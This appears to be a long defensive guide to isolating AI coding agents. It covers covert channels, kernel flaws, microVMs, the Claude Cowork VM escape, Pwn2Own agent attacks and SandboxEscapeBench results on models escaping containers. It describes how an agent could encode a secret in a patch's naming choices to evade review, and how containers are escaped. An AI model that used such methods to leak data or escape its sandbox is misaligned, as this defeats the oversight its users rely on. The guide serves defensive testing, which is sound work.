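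The VMSCAPE attack leaked QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4 processors. Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* quotes the researchers as needing 772 seconds to find and extract a disk encryption key, while Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* gives about 1,092 seconds. The two figures may come from different versions of the paper. At 32 bytes per second, a 256-bit key takes one second to leak, so nearly all of either total was spent finding it.

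The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations, including Alder Lake and newer, as affected. Linux now clears branch predictions before QEMU or a similar process runs. This typically slows performance by about 1%, according to Linux Adictos. The slowdown is greatest for virtual machines that switch to such a process often, according to the Linux kernel's *x86/vmscape* commit message. Reading `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities/vmscape` on the host shows whether the fix is active.

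### How much a slow channel can carry

Lampson's load channel works without special knowledge of the hardware. In the version described in UNC course notes, the sender computes for a fixed time to send a 1 and sleeps for the same time to send a 0, while the receiver monitors the load. Other programs also affect the load, so some bits are received incorrectly.

Suppose the sender transmits one symbol a second and the receiver misreads 10% of them, with both symbols equally likely to be misread. Channel capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably with the best possible error correction. For *r* symbols a second and an error rate *p*, it is

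*C* = *r* (1 − *H*(*p*)), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Here *H*(0.1) is about 0.47, so the capacity is 0.53 bits a second. Sending a 256-bit key therefore takes at least 256 / 0.53 seconds, or about eight minutes. A crude method, which repeats each bit five times and takes the majority, needs about 21 minutes. It leaves roughly two wrong bits, which a receiver who can test candidate keys could correct by trial.

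The formula can also be used to check published rates. For one of their page-cache channels, Neela and colleagues report a raw speed of 34.6 kB a second, an error rate of 1.8% and a capacity of 33.9 kB a second. The formula gives a capacity of 30.1 kB a second for that speed and error rate. An error rate of 0.18% would give 33.9, so a decimal point is probably misplaced.

The next table converts the rates into transfer times, excluding the time needed to find the secret. The two speculative attacks read memory rather than files, so their values in the last column are only a comparison of speed.

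| Channel | Rate | 256-bit key | 100 MB repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load, as in the example | 0.53 bits/s | 8 minutes | 48 years |
| VMScape | 32 bytes/s | 1 second | 36 days |
| Page cache, 2019 | 7.04 kB/s | 5 milliseconds | 4 hours |
| Training Solo | 17 kB/s | 2 milliseconds | 1.6 hours |
| Page cache with `cachestat` | 37.7 kB/s | 1 millisecond | 44 minutes |

A slow channel is enough to leak a key because the key is short and stays valid until its owner replaces it. The sender can repeat it for hours to correct errors. A whole repository is too large for the slowest channels, though an attacker may want only a few files. The page cache is a covert channel fast enough to carry the whole repository.

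### The agent's own output

An attacker may not need any of these channels, because the agent's answers, commits and logs can also carry secrets out. These are Lampson's legitimate channels, and a single 10 kB patch can hold more than 300 keys of 256 bits. No file rule can close this route, because the agent has to read the source and write a result to do its work.

The developer can see this output, so a careless leak may be obvious in review, but a deliberate one can be hard to recognise. If a patch contains 256 places where either of two names, orderings or layouts would work, those choices can encode a 256-bit key without breaking the code, and searching the patch for the key's text wouldn't find it.

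Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels is masking, in which the caller determines what goes into them. A customer can work out the correct bill in advance and reject any other, but the developer can't do this with a patch, because if she could specify the correct one she wouldn't need the agent. She can limit the agent's choices by running a formatter and rejecting changes to unrelated files, though it will still have many.

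Hiding her keys protects them here, because the agent can't encode what it never read, but her confidential source code is exposed because the agent can read it. If she publishes the agent's patch or sends its logs to an outside service, she has to assume that they may contain anything the agent could read.

A command could also recover a key through a side channel, such as processor cache timing, and put it in a test's output, even in a sandbox with no network. For most agent sessions, though, keeping secrets out of the sandbox and reviewing the output will prevent more leakage than defending against cache timing.

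### What the defences cost

Lampson suggested that the system could hide a program's effect on the machine by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity. If that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. Slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels would slow the systems unreasonably. Hiding time is particularly hard because users can consult a clock outside the system.

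| Defence | Main cost | What it closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and microcode updates | Some speed; about 1% typically for VMScape | Known speculative attacks | Page cache, processor caches, undiscovered flaws |
| Private copies of shared files | Disk space and memory | Page-cache monitoring of those files | Channels in the hardware |
| Separate cores | Idle processor time | Caches and predictions private to one core | Page cache, shared caches, memory chips |
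| Coarser timers | Less accurate profiling and timing | Some fast measurements | Channels that need no clock, or can run slowly |
| Dedicated machine | A second computer to buy and maintain | Channels through the developer's hardware and kernel | Network access and the agent's output |

Running the sandbox on separate cores reduces leakage only if it has both hardware threads of each core, because two threads on one core share its caches. Separate cores don't help against page cache attacks, which Gruss and colleagues found worked equally well from any core.

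Coarser timers don't affect system calls that report directly whether a page is in memory. They do make it harder to time a single read, since a clock that ticks once a millisecond can't distinguish a read of 0.86 microseconds from one of 46.66. But a program could use 100 pages for each bit and time all the reads together, which would take about 0.1 or 4.7 milliseconds. If that cut the 4.3 kB/s channel to a hundredth of its speed, the channel would still carry a 256-bit key in under a second.

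A dedicated machine gives the broadest protection against side channels, because the developer's keys and other programs aren't on the same hardware. It need not be expensive if she already has an old laptop. Renting a virtual machine from a cloud provider also keeps the agent off her main computer, but the agent may share a processor with the provider's other customers unless she pays for a whole server.

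## Judging the risk of sharing a kernel with the host

A separate machine also protects the developer against flaws in her own kernel, a more direct risk than leakage through timing. With bubblewrap, Landlock, Seatbelt or a container, that kernel handles every request from the agent's commands. If a request triggers a flaw in it, the commands may get past all the file rules.

### Why one flaw is enough

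The kernel's own memory holds the sandbox's rules, including the list of mounts, the Landlock layers, and each process's user ID and capabilities. All kernel code can access this memory. A flaw that lets a process change kernel memory therefore lets it change the rules or make itself the administrator of the whole machine.

The flaw can be in any kernel code that a sandboxed command can reach, even code that doesn't handle files, such as the packet filter or the encryption interface. The kernel code that a program can reach is called its attack surface, and most of the debate about shared kernels is about how large that surface is.

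iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* lists three ways out of a container: a mistake in its configuration, a flaw in the program that starts it, and a flaw in the kernel. User namespaces help with the first two, because a process that gets out usually has few rights on the host. They don't help with the third, because a kernel exploit usually gives the attacker administrator rights on the host whatever rights the process had before.

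### How user namespaces add to the attack surface

User namespaces let bubblewrap work without administrator rights, but the capabilities they grant also let processes reach more of the host kernel's code. For example, a process with network capabilities in its own namespace can send rules to nf_tables, the Linux packet filter. If the process lacked those capabilities, the kernel would reject the request before nf_tables processed it.

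For *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary*, Edera tested 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Amazon's Kubernetes service, running Linux 6.18. The container could reach 8 of them without a user namespace and 27 with one. An operation could count as reachable even if it failed. For example, two nf_tables requests returned "invalid argument", which shows that the kernel had begun to examine them, and the code that examines them could contain a flaw.

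Edera reports 21 newly reachable operations, an increase of 262% over the original 8. The total inside the namespace is 27 rather than 29, so two operations that worked before must have stopped working there. The net gain is 19 operations, or about 238%, but 21 is the better measure of newly exposed code. Edera prints results for 16 of the 40 operations, and these show only one of the two losses, the ability to create another user namespace.

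Neither percentage measures risk, because both depend on which 40 operations Edera chose and give each the same weight. Changing the root directory counts as much as creating an nf_tables table, although Edera says nf_tables has 300,000 lines of code. In a more informative Edera test, the container tried to create 20 types of virtual network device from inside a user namespace. It created 9 and reached the driver code for the other 11, and the kernel loaded more than 15 modules to handle the requests.

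Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option stops a sandboxed command from regaining capabilities by creating another user namespace. The option suits an agent's commands because Bubblewrap needs a user namespace but most builds don't. It may break tests that start a program with its own namespace sandbox, such as a web browser.

### How many kernel flaws needed a user namespace

Edera also catalogued Linux kernel flaws from 2020 to 2025, but it gives three inconsistent accounts of how they depended on user namespaces. In one passage, it says that 40 flaws were reachable only with user namespaces enabled. In another, it counts "40+" flaws for which user namespaces were either necessary or made an attack substantially easier. In a third, it says that every one of them required user namespaces.

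The breakdown by subsystem adds up to 42 flaws, including 18 in the packet filter, 6 in eBPF (which lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel) and 3 in io_uring (which handles file and network requests in batches). The claim that all of them required user namespaces is doubtful for eBPF. Edera's own probe failed to load an eBPF program with or without a user namespace, and many older kernels let ordinary users load some eBPF programs without one. The claim is much more plausible for the packet filter, because changing its rules requires a network capability that ordinary users lack.

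Edera has a commercial interest because the solution it recommends is its own hypervisor. iximiuz Labs, which says it has no association with Edera, finds the argument convincing but runs its own service on other hypervisors.

Google's data gives a more cautious estimate. Google has paid researchers for kernel exploits since 2020, and Google (2023) reviewed 42 submissions. *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction* (Johansen, 2023), a page of AppArmor documentation, cites Google's finding that 44% of the exploits required unprivileged user namespaces. Turning the feature off would have stopped those exploits.

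Each of Google's cases is a submitted exploit, which is stronger evidence than a list of flaws. But the researchers were competing for rewards of up to $133,000, so the sample reflects what was worth attacking under Google's rules. Google also develops gVisor, an alternative to ordinary containers, so it isn't entirely disinterested either. Its later kernelCTF programme supports the same general view by offering a $20,000 bonus for exploits that work without unprivileged user namespaces.

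### Ubuntu's compromise

Ubuntu's AppArmor restriction on user namespaces can block attacks on the kernel, as a flaw in Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch in the Linux kernel, showed in July 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw (CVE-2026-64531) let ordinary users gain administrator access on many distributions in their default configuration if they could create user namespaces. Openwall (2026) reports that the standard policy in Ubuntu 26.04 blocked the attack on desktops, servers and cloud machines, but that the attack worked with the policy turned off.

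This result supports giving bubblewrap its own AppArmor profile rather than turning off the restriction for the whole machine, which would have left the machine open to this flaw. Researchers at the security company Qualys found in 2025 that ordinary users could bypass the restriction, so it isn't a complete defence.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Three disclosures within about two weeks in spring 2026 showed what a shared kernel can cost. All involved the shared page cache.

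On 29 April, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user become administrator on major distributions, including Ubuntu 24.04 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1. The flaw had been in the kernel's encryption interface since 2017. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* reports that Theori found it with an AI tool, Xint Code, in about an hour of scanning after a single prompt.

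On 7 May, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two flaws. The first is in the code for IPsec, a protocol for encrypted network traffic, and an attacker needs permission to create a namespace to exploit it. The second is in the code for RxRPC, a less common network protocol, and an attacker can exploit it without that permission. Most distributions don't include the RxRPC module, but Ubuntu loads it by default. Ubuntu's restriction on creating namespaces could therefore block the first flaw and still leave the machine open to the second.

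The fix for the IPsec flaw then introduced another flaw, Fragnesia. Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on Kim's analysis that the kernel had been exposed for about nine days, starting with the 5 May patch. Exploiting Fragnesia also required permission to create user namespaces, unless the attacker combined it with another flaw. The first proposed fix for Fragnesia was incomplete, so Kim advised people to keep the affected network modules disabled.

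| Flaw | Public in 2026 | Kernel code | Needs a user namespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | 5 February, with the fix | Packet filter (nf_tables) | Yes |
| Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431 | 29 April | Encryption interface | No |
| Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43284 | 7 May | IPsec | Yes |
| Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43500 | 7 May | RxRPC | No |
| Fragnesia | 13 May | Network code changed by the Dirty Frag patch | Yes, unless combined with another flaw |
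| CVE-2026-64531 | 28 July | Open vSwitch | Yes |

Releasing a fix doesn't immediately remove the danger. The Hacker News reports that public exploits for the packet-filter flaw appeared in April and June, months after the February patch.

Namespaces didn't contain the page-cache flaws because programs inside and outside the sandbox still use the same cached copies of files. Read-only mounts didn't stop the flaws either. Such a mount blocks requests to write to files, but these flaws caused the kernel itself to write to the cached copies while it was encrypting data or processing network traffic.

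Every program that then used the file, inside or outside the sandbox, got the altered version. The file on disk stayed the same, so the change lasted only as long as the cached copy. But an attacker who had become administrator in the meantime could have made other changes that lasted.

Giving the sandbox its own copies of system files would probably have kept these writes from reaching the host's programs. A seccomp filter could also block Copy Fail by denying the socket type used to reach the encryption interface. Theori recommended such a filter for untrusted processes until a patched kernel was available. Neither measure would protect against a flaw that corrupts kernel memory through another system call.

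Copy Fail isn't the only kernel flaw found with the help of AI, though InfoQ mentions no role for AI in finding Dirty Frag. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude Code to find five kernel flaws, one of them 23 years old. Kernel maintainers told him that their security lists now receive five to ten valid reports a day. More reports lead to more fixes, but attackers can use the same tools, so a machine that gets kernel updates late is at greater risk than before.

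### What gVisor and microVMs put in between

gVisor and microVMs both keep untrusted code from making ordinary system calls directly to the host's kernel. In gVisor, a program called the Sentry receives the calls and carries out most of them itself, making a limited set of its own calls to the host. In a microVM, a guest kernel handles the calls, and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor provides its disk and network devices.

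Andronchik and Lokhmakov also ran the same data-processing job 100 times in the five products they tested for information leaks, and counted the different system calls the isolating program made to the host. The table also gives the flaws published in the two years to 20 May 2026 and the state of each product's default version that month.

| Product and isolating program | Different host system calls | Published flaws | Of these, escapes | Default version in May 2026 |
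|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 8 | 2 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |
| e2b (Firecracker microVM) | 13 | 2 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 25 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1 to 3 months |
| gVisor | 41 | 3 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona (runc container) | 62 | 4 | 4 | Current |

**Exposed code.** The microVMs used the fewest kinds of system call, and the container used the most. If an attacker takes over the isolating program itself, a seccomp filter can still limit which calls are available. Firecracker's filter allows 55 and gVisor's allows 84, but the libkrun process in microsandbox had no filter, so this protection can differ greatly between microVM products.

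The study also tested 14 kernel features that past exploits have used. Code in gVisor could reach 5 of them, compared with 7 in e2b, 11 in microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. The higher count doesn't make arrakis weaker than a container, because the tests ran inside each sandbox. In a microVM such as arrakis, most of these requests go to the guest's kernel, while in a container such as Daytona they go to the host's. However, arrakis's default image lets ordinary programs in the guest use the interface for starting further virtual machines, which does deserve attention.

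**Flaw history.** All four runc flaws could lead to an escape, which is consistent with runc containers running directly on the host's kernel. gVisor's three flaws leaked information or had effects confined to the sandbox. The microVMs' record worsened in 2026, with two escape flaws in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor. The study found no complete public attack for the two most severe, CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker and CVE-2026-45782 in Cloud Hypervisor.

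On Linux, these microVMs also depend on KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. iximiuz Labs names two recent KVM flaws, Januscape and Zapscape, that let code escape from the guest to the host. It also lists flaws from 2026 in VMware ESX and Xen. A separate kernel reduces what untrusted code can reach on the host, but some host code is always reachable.

These counts are too small to rank the products. libkrun's count of zero may only mean that few people have looked, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no project that fuzzes it (tests it with large numbers of generated inputs). Firecracker had no fuzzer in its public code either, but Google continuously fuzzes gVisor.

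The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, but most of them have nothing to do with escaping a sandbox, so that number isn't comparable with the others. Even so, a container exposes its host to every kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. The study classes Copy Fail as a direct risk to runc and a risk only to the guest's kernel in a microVM, and says that gVisor is largely unaffected. The gVisor project keeps a list of high-impact kernel flaws that gVisor defended against, but it selects the entries itself and describes the list as incomplete.

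### Patch delay

A separate kernel adds software that someone has to update. The Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc projects normally release a fix on the day they announce a flaw. The gVisor project often releases the fix long before the announcement. For its four most recent flaws, the fix was available 165 to 458 days before.

The products built on these programs can be much slower to adopt security fixes. arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025 and had missed 12 releases, including the one that fixed the escape flaw. The self-hosted version of e2b had gone at least 44 days without Firecracker's fix for CVE-2026-5747. Daytona, which has the weakest isolation of the five, was up to date because its standard installation gets runc from Docker. The strength of a product's isolation is therefore a poor guide to whether it has the latest fixes.

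Users of a shared kernel may also wait for security fixes. The fix for Copy Fail entered the main Linux source code on 1 April, but major distributions began shipping it only after Theori's disclosure on 29 April. The developer then had to install the update and usually restart her laptop. With a microVM on Linux, she depends on updates to the host's kernel, the virtual machine monitor and the guest's kernel. Updating the guest's kernel is normally less urgent, as long as the host doesn't rely on it to protect anything.

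### Start-up cost and the design of SideKernel

SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for macOS, uses Apple's Virtualization framework to start a small Linux kernel, separate from the host's, with an Ubuntu system. The developer has to wait for the microVM to start, but only once per session rather than once per command, because each session gets a new one.

Neither Prasakis nor Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured start-up times. gVisor has no guest kernel to start, but the Sentry's work on each system call probably slows builds that open many files. In Prasakis's survey, only 4 of the 33 current and former sandbox users complained about speed. Having to set up tools again was a more common complaint, which SideKernel addresses with a command that saves installed packages and settings for later sessions.

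SideKernel makes the current folder writable inside the microVM. The agent can ask for another file, but the user has to approve the request on the Mac. A proxy on the Mac injects the login credentials for Claude. A switch can block all network traffic except the connection to Claude, and turning it off requires the user's approval.

Some of these choices favour convenience over protection. The writable folder includes `.git` and the editor's settings, so escapes through host programs remain possible. SideKernel also makes any network port opened inside the microVM available on the Mac, which Prasakis lists as a risk because the service behind the port could be malicious.

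Prasakis says nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. He tested it on only two generations of Apple processors and compared it with other products himself. SideKernel is unsuitable for testing native macOS apps because its guest runs Linux.

### The Claude Cowork escape

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent for general computer work. On a Mac, its local mode also uses Apple's framework to run commands in a Linux virtual machine. Felix, an Anthropic developer, said in an online discussion that the company chose this design partly for "hard guarantees at the boundary".

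On 23 July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI reported that the agent could leave this virtual machine and read SSH keys and cloud credentials on the Mac. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes how two weaknesses together made this possible. Cowork gave the virtual machine read and write access to the Mac's whole filesystem and relied on the guest's kernel to let only the guest's administrator use that access. A flaw in that kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary process in the guest become administrator and reach every file that the logged-in Mac user could.

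This attack was a policy escape, as defined earlier, because the host had given the virtual machine access to files outside the folder the user had connected. The kernel flaw only gave the agent the rights it needed inside the guest. The hypervisor didn't fail. Techzine also identifies the writable share as the source of the access, and neither account reports a flaw in Apple's framework.

Cowork was therefore relying on a Linux kernel to protect the Mac's files from untrusted code, a dependence that a virtual machine is supposed to remove. Anthropic's documentation says that an organisation can limit which folders its users attach, and that if the list of allowed folders is empty, the agent can't read or write the user's files. If Cowork shared the whole disk regardless of the list, this protection also depended on the guest's kernel.

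TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* says the kernel flaw was fixed in mid-June. Updating the guest would have blocked this attack, but the next flaw of the same kind would have exposed the same files. Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the share read-only. Sharing only those folders is the better fix, because a read-only share of the whole disk would still expose the developer's keys.

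Accomplish AI estimated that the problem exposed about 500,000 macOS users. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't fix the flaw directly. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who chose local mode remained exposed unless they changed its configuration.

Cowork also had a flaw in how it started the virtual machine. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-7574*, versions from 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0 checked that the disk image existed and had the right version marker, but not whether anyone had changed its contents. A program already running as the Mac user could alter the image so that its own code ran in every later session, with access to the shared folders. Checking the image against a known cryptographic hash before each start would prevent this. SideKernel pins its kernel and Ubuntu system to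 such hashes.

### When to use a separate kernel

Mistaken commands are very unlikely to exploit a kernel flaw, so the decision to share a kernel depends mostly on whether the code might be hostile or come from a capable model trying to get past a limit. It also depends on the value of everything else on the machine, since a kernel escape exposes all of it.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Reason |
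|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a familiar project with packages already in use | Shared kernel, kept up to date | Mistakes are the main risk |
| Agent installs new packages or runs an unfamiliar repository | Separate kernel | The code may be hostile |
| Agent runs unattended for hours | Separate kernel | Nobody is there to notice an attack |
| The host's kernel gets updates weeks late | Separate kernel, updated separately | Public exploits may work in the meantime |
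| One server runs code for several customers | Separate kernel for each | One escape would expose everyone |
| Agent builds and tests a macOS app | Seatbelt, or a spare Mac | A Linux guest can't run the app |

For the failing parser test, bubblewrap is a reasonable choice if the developer's kernel is current and the fix needs no new packages. She should add `--disable-userns` and a seccomp filter to the earlier command. If the agent has to try several unfamiliar packages, she should run it in a microVM, or in gVisor if she works on Linux and doesn't want to manage a guest kernel.

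She should assume that the agent can become administrator inside a microVM, so the host should share only the project folder and her keys should stay outside. She also needs to know who updates the virtual machine monitor and how quickly, because a product that stays on one version for a year may leave her exposed to escapes that newer versions fix.

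## Testing whether the boundary holds

Ordinary builds succeed even in a sandbox that enforces nothing, so a successful build doesn't show that the sandbox works. In autumn 2025, Claude Code users who set an empty list of allowed domains had open network access for up to five weeks, and their sessions would have run normally. The most direct way to find such a fault is to attempt what the policy forbids.

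### A procedure for one laptop

The developer can test her sandbox with harmless attempts on files and servers that she has set up for the purpose.

1. Confirm that the sandbox is active. On Linux, `readlink /proc/self/ns/mnt` prints a number for the current mount namespace. A command in a bubblewrap sandbox should print a different number from the one in her own terminal. Landlock leaves this number unchanged and macOS has no `/proc`, so there she has to rely on the refusals in step 4.
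2. Plant the markers. She puts files containing random strings beside the real secrets, for example in her home directory and in `~/.ssh`. She also starts a web server on another machine and has it log every connection. She shouldn't use real keys, because the agent sends the output of its commands to the model provider.
3. Run every attempt in her own terminal, outside the sandbox. They should all succeed. She then restores the markers.
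4. Have the agent run the same attempts inside the sandbox.
5. Repeat them from child processes, such as a Python script, a freshly compiled test program and a background process that outlives the command. Then repeat them through the agent's other tools.
6. Run the real build and tests, which should still work.
7. Restart the agent program and the editor, and repeat the attempts. Some faults appear only then, such as the missing settings file whose hooks Claude Code ran at its next start.
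8. Repeat everything after each update to the agent program, the editor's extensions, the operating system or the policy.

| Attempt | Where to look | The boundary holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Read the marker in the home directory | The command's output | The random string is absent |
| Add a line to that marker | The file on the host | The file is unchanged |
| Create a file in `.git` and in `.vscode` | The project on the host | Neither file exists |
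| Connect to the marker server by its address, ignoring the proxy | The server's log | The log has no entry |
| Connect to the marker server through the proxy | The proxy's and the server's logs | The proxy refused and the server saw nothing |
| Look up a random name under a domain she owns | The domain's name server | The name never arrived |
| Connect to the SSH agent's and Docker's sockets | The command's output | Both connections fail |
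| Connect to a test server on the laptop, outside the sandbox | That server's log | The log has no entry |

The tester has to check writes from the host, because a write can succeed inside the sandbox without changing the host's file. In the earlier bubblewrap sandbox, a command that appends a line to a marker file in `/home/ana` gets no error, but it creates a new file in the in-memory root and leaves the real marker unchanged.

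An attempt can also fail for a reason unrelated to the sandbox. Step 3 catches a mistyped address or a missing program, but not differences in the environment. For example, a program that reads the path of the SSH agent's socket from an environment variable fails if the launcher has cleared that variable, even if the socket is still accessible. The test should therefore specify the socket's path directly.

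Step 6 checks for the opposite fault, a policy too strict for anyone to do the work. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under strict security policies, describes replaying each task's reference solution under the strictest policy before interpreting any agent's result. If the policy forbids something the task requires, every agent will fail. The developer can do the same with a commit whose tests are known to pass.

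### Two projects that tested their own sandboxes

Researchers who compare coding agents have a reason to test their sandboxes, because the results are worthless if an agent can read the hidden tests or the reference solution.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) measures whether agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. An audit of the first run found that agents could read files outside their task directory, including the hidden tests and reference solutions. Singh stopped using those results as evidence, though the paper doesn't report that any agent copied an answer.

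Singh then moved the agents into containers that held only the task's files and a copy of the agent program's login. If the container can't start, the run stops. In three acceptance tests, neither the agent nor the model that maintains its memory could read a planted marker, and both could still do their work. Singh doesn't claim that the containers isolate the network, because the agent program has to contact its model.

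A scan of the later runs for leaked answers raised false alarms, because some of the strings it searched for, such as "1-based", also appeared in text the agents were allowed to see. The developer can avoid this by using long random strings as markers.

In *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026), the agents' commands ran under Seatbelt on macOS. Before each campaign, five probes tried forbidden reads, writes and connections. The program that launches the agents will not start unless every probe passed on its last run with the current version of the script.

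These probes still did not detect that the agent program's own file-reading tool ran outside Seatbelt, as Claude Code's does. The credentials probe passed because it tested reads only through the shell and a program started from the shell, both of which were inside the sandbox.

Hickey fixed this by deriving 132 permission rules for the tools from the same list of paths that Seatbelt used. He tested the fix by putting marker text in a file. Without the new rules, the text appeared in the agent's final message, and with them the agent reported that it couldn't read the file. The failing run is also useful because it shows that the test can detect the fault.

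He also found that one checking program had been running unconfined, even though a comment in its source code described a sandbox.

### A ready-made list of attempts

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) offers 51 tests for Linux systems that run code written by language models. Nineteen check whether code can get information about the system and its directories, 17 check whether it can change files or permissions, 8 check whether it can contact outside services, and 7 simulate dangerous operations such as filling the disk.

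The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source AI evaluation platform that runs untrusted code under gVisor with nearly all network traffic blocked. Dyff blocked all eight kinds of outside contact. The researchers also made the same attempts on a research laptop without a sandbox, which amounts to step 3 of the developer's procedure, and all of them succeeded. During the tests, they also found environment variables containing keys and network addresses, and reviewed whether the container needed them.

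Raw counts from such a suite need interpretation. The suite found 5,901 writable files on Dyff, but the only writable directories were `/tmp` and `/proc`, and neither offered an easy way to change the host.

Rabin and colleagues record an attempt as "Denied" both when the system refuses it and when it doesn't produce the expected result, so a faulty test can look like a working boundary. For safety, they also replaced many destructive operations with milder checks. For instance, they inferred from a file's permissions whether code could change it, instead of trying to change it. That check could mislead on a system with Landlock or Seatbelt, which can refuse a write that the ordinary permissions allow.

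### What each method can show

Marker tests check whether the policy works as written on one machine. They can't find an unknown kernel flaw or a route the tester didn't think of. Other methods can find some of these, but each misses certain problems too.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | Rules that allow more than their author meant | Flaws in the code that enforces the rules | Deshotels and colleagues' search of an iOS profile |
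| Counting reachable kernel code | How much code an attacker can try to exploit | Whether that code has a flaw | Edera's probe |
| Fuzzing | Inputs that make the code crash or misbehave | Design faults, such as sharing too many directories | Google's fuzzing of gVisor |
| Flaw history | Mistakes that recur, and how fast the project repairs them | Flaws that nobody has looked for | Andronchik and Lokhmakov's counts |
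| Expert attack | That a working attack exists | What other experts, or more time, would find | Pwn2Own |
| Agents set to escape | How often one model succeeds with a given budget | What the next model can do | SandboxEscapeBench |

In the Claude Cowork escape, the virtual machine had access to the Mac's whole disk. A tester could have found this by reading the configuration, but not by fuzzing the hypervisor, which worked correctly.

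Choosing between sandboxes is harder than testing one because, as Rashidi notes, researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark.

### Expert attacks at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

The Pwn2Own contest pays researchers for demonstrating previously unknown flaws. Its May 2026 event in Berlin added a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets.

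Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), contestants attacking an AI agent had to exploit it through something they controlled, such as a web page or a repository, while the agent did a common task. Persuading the model to produce forbidden text didn't count unless it crossed a security boundary. The rules also excluded flaws that require an unsafe mode or a mode without permission prompts. A separate category covered containers and microVMs, where an entry had to start inside the guest and run code on the host. That category offered $100,000 for breaking out of Firecracker.

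All three agents had exploitable flaws. According to Rashidi, one entry earned $40,000 for a single flaw in how Codex handled input, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendor already knew about, which the contest calls collisions. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that contestants across all categories earned $523,000 for 24 new flaws on the first day. Rashidi gives totals of $1,298,250 and 47 flaws for the whole event.

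Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in all three agents to developer tools with too much power and misplaced trust between agents and users. These weaknesses resemble the host-program escapes described earlier more than kernel exploits. Trend Micro runs the contest and sells security products.

The contest results can't be used to rank the agents, because the number of successful entries depends on how many teams chose each target and what the prize was worth to them. The scope rules also exclude sessions in which commands run without approval, which are the ones that depend most on a sandbox. The Antigravity escape on macOS required such a session, so an equivalent flaw in one of the three agents would probably not have qualified.

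### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which language models attacked containers directly. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The SandboxEscapeBench benchmark runs each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that breaks out is still confined. A file on the virtual machine's disk, outside the container, holds a secret string. The model gets a shell in the container, usually as administrator, and instructions to retrieve the string. It is told that it has to escape but not which weakness the container has. A trial succeeds only if the model submits the exact string.

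The researchers put a known weakness in each of the 18 scenarios. Four concern Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the container's settings, such as an exposed Docker socket, or the software that starts it, such as an old version of runc. Six involve the kernel, mostly through old flaws. One expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others independently gave similar ratings.

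The first results, from March 2026, cover nine models with five trials per scenario. Each trial could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did best.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Estimated time for an expert | Success of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | Up to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
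| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% |

Across all scenarios, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of trials, Opus 4.5 in 49%, GPT-5.2 in 27%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. Marchand and colleagues elsewhere give 56% for Opus 4.5, but the results by difficulty allow at most 44 successes in 90 trials, or 49%. The higher figure may leave out 13 trials that errors interrupted.

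Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Many trials cost around a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap. Hints about which weakness to look for helped both leading models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, when the budget was below 100,000 tokens. With more tokens, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but did little for GPT-5.

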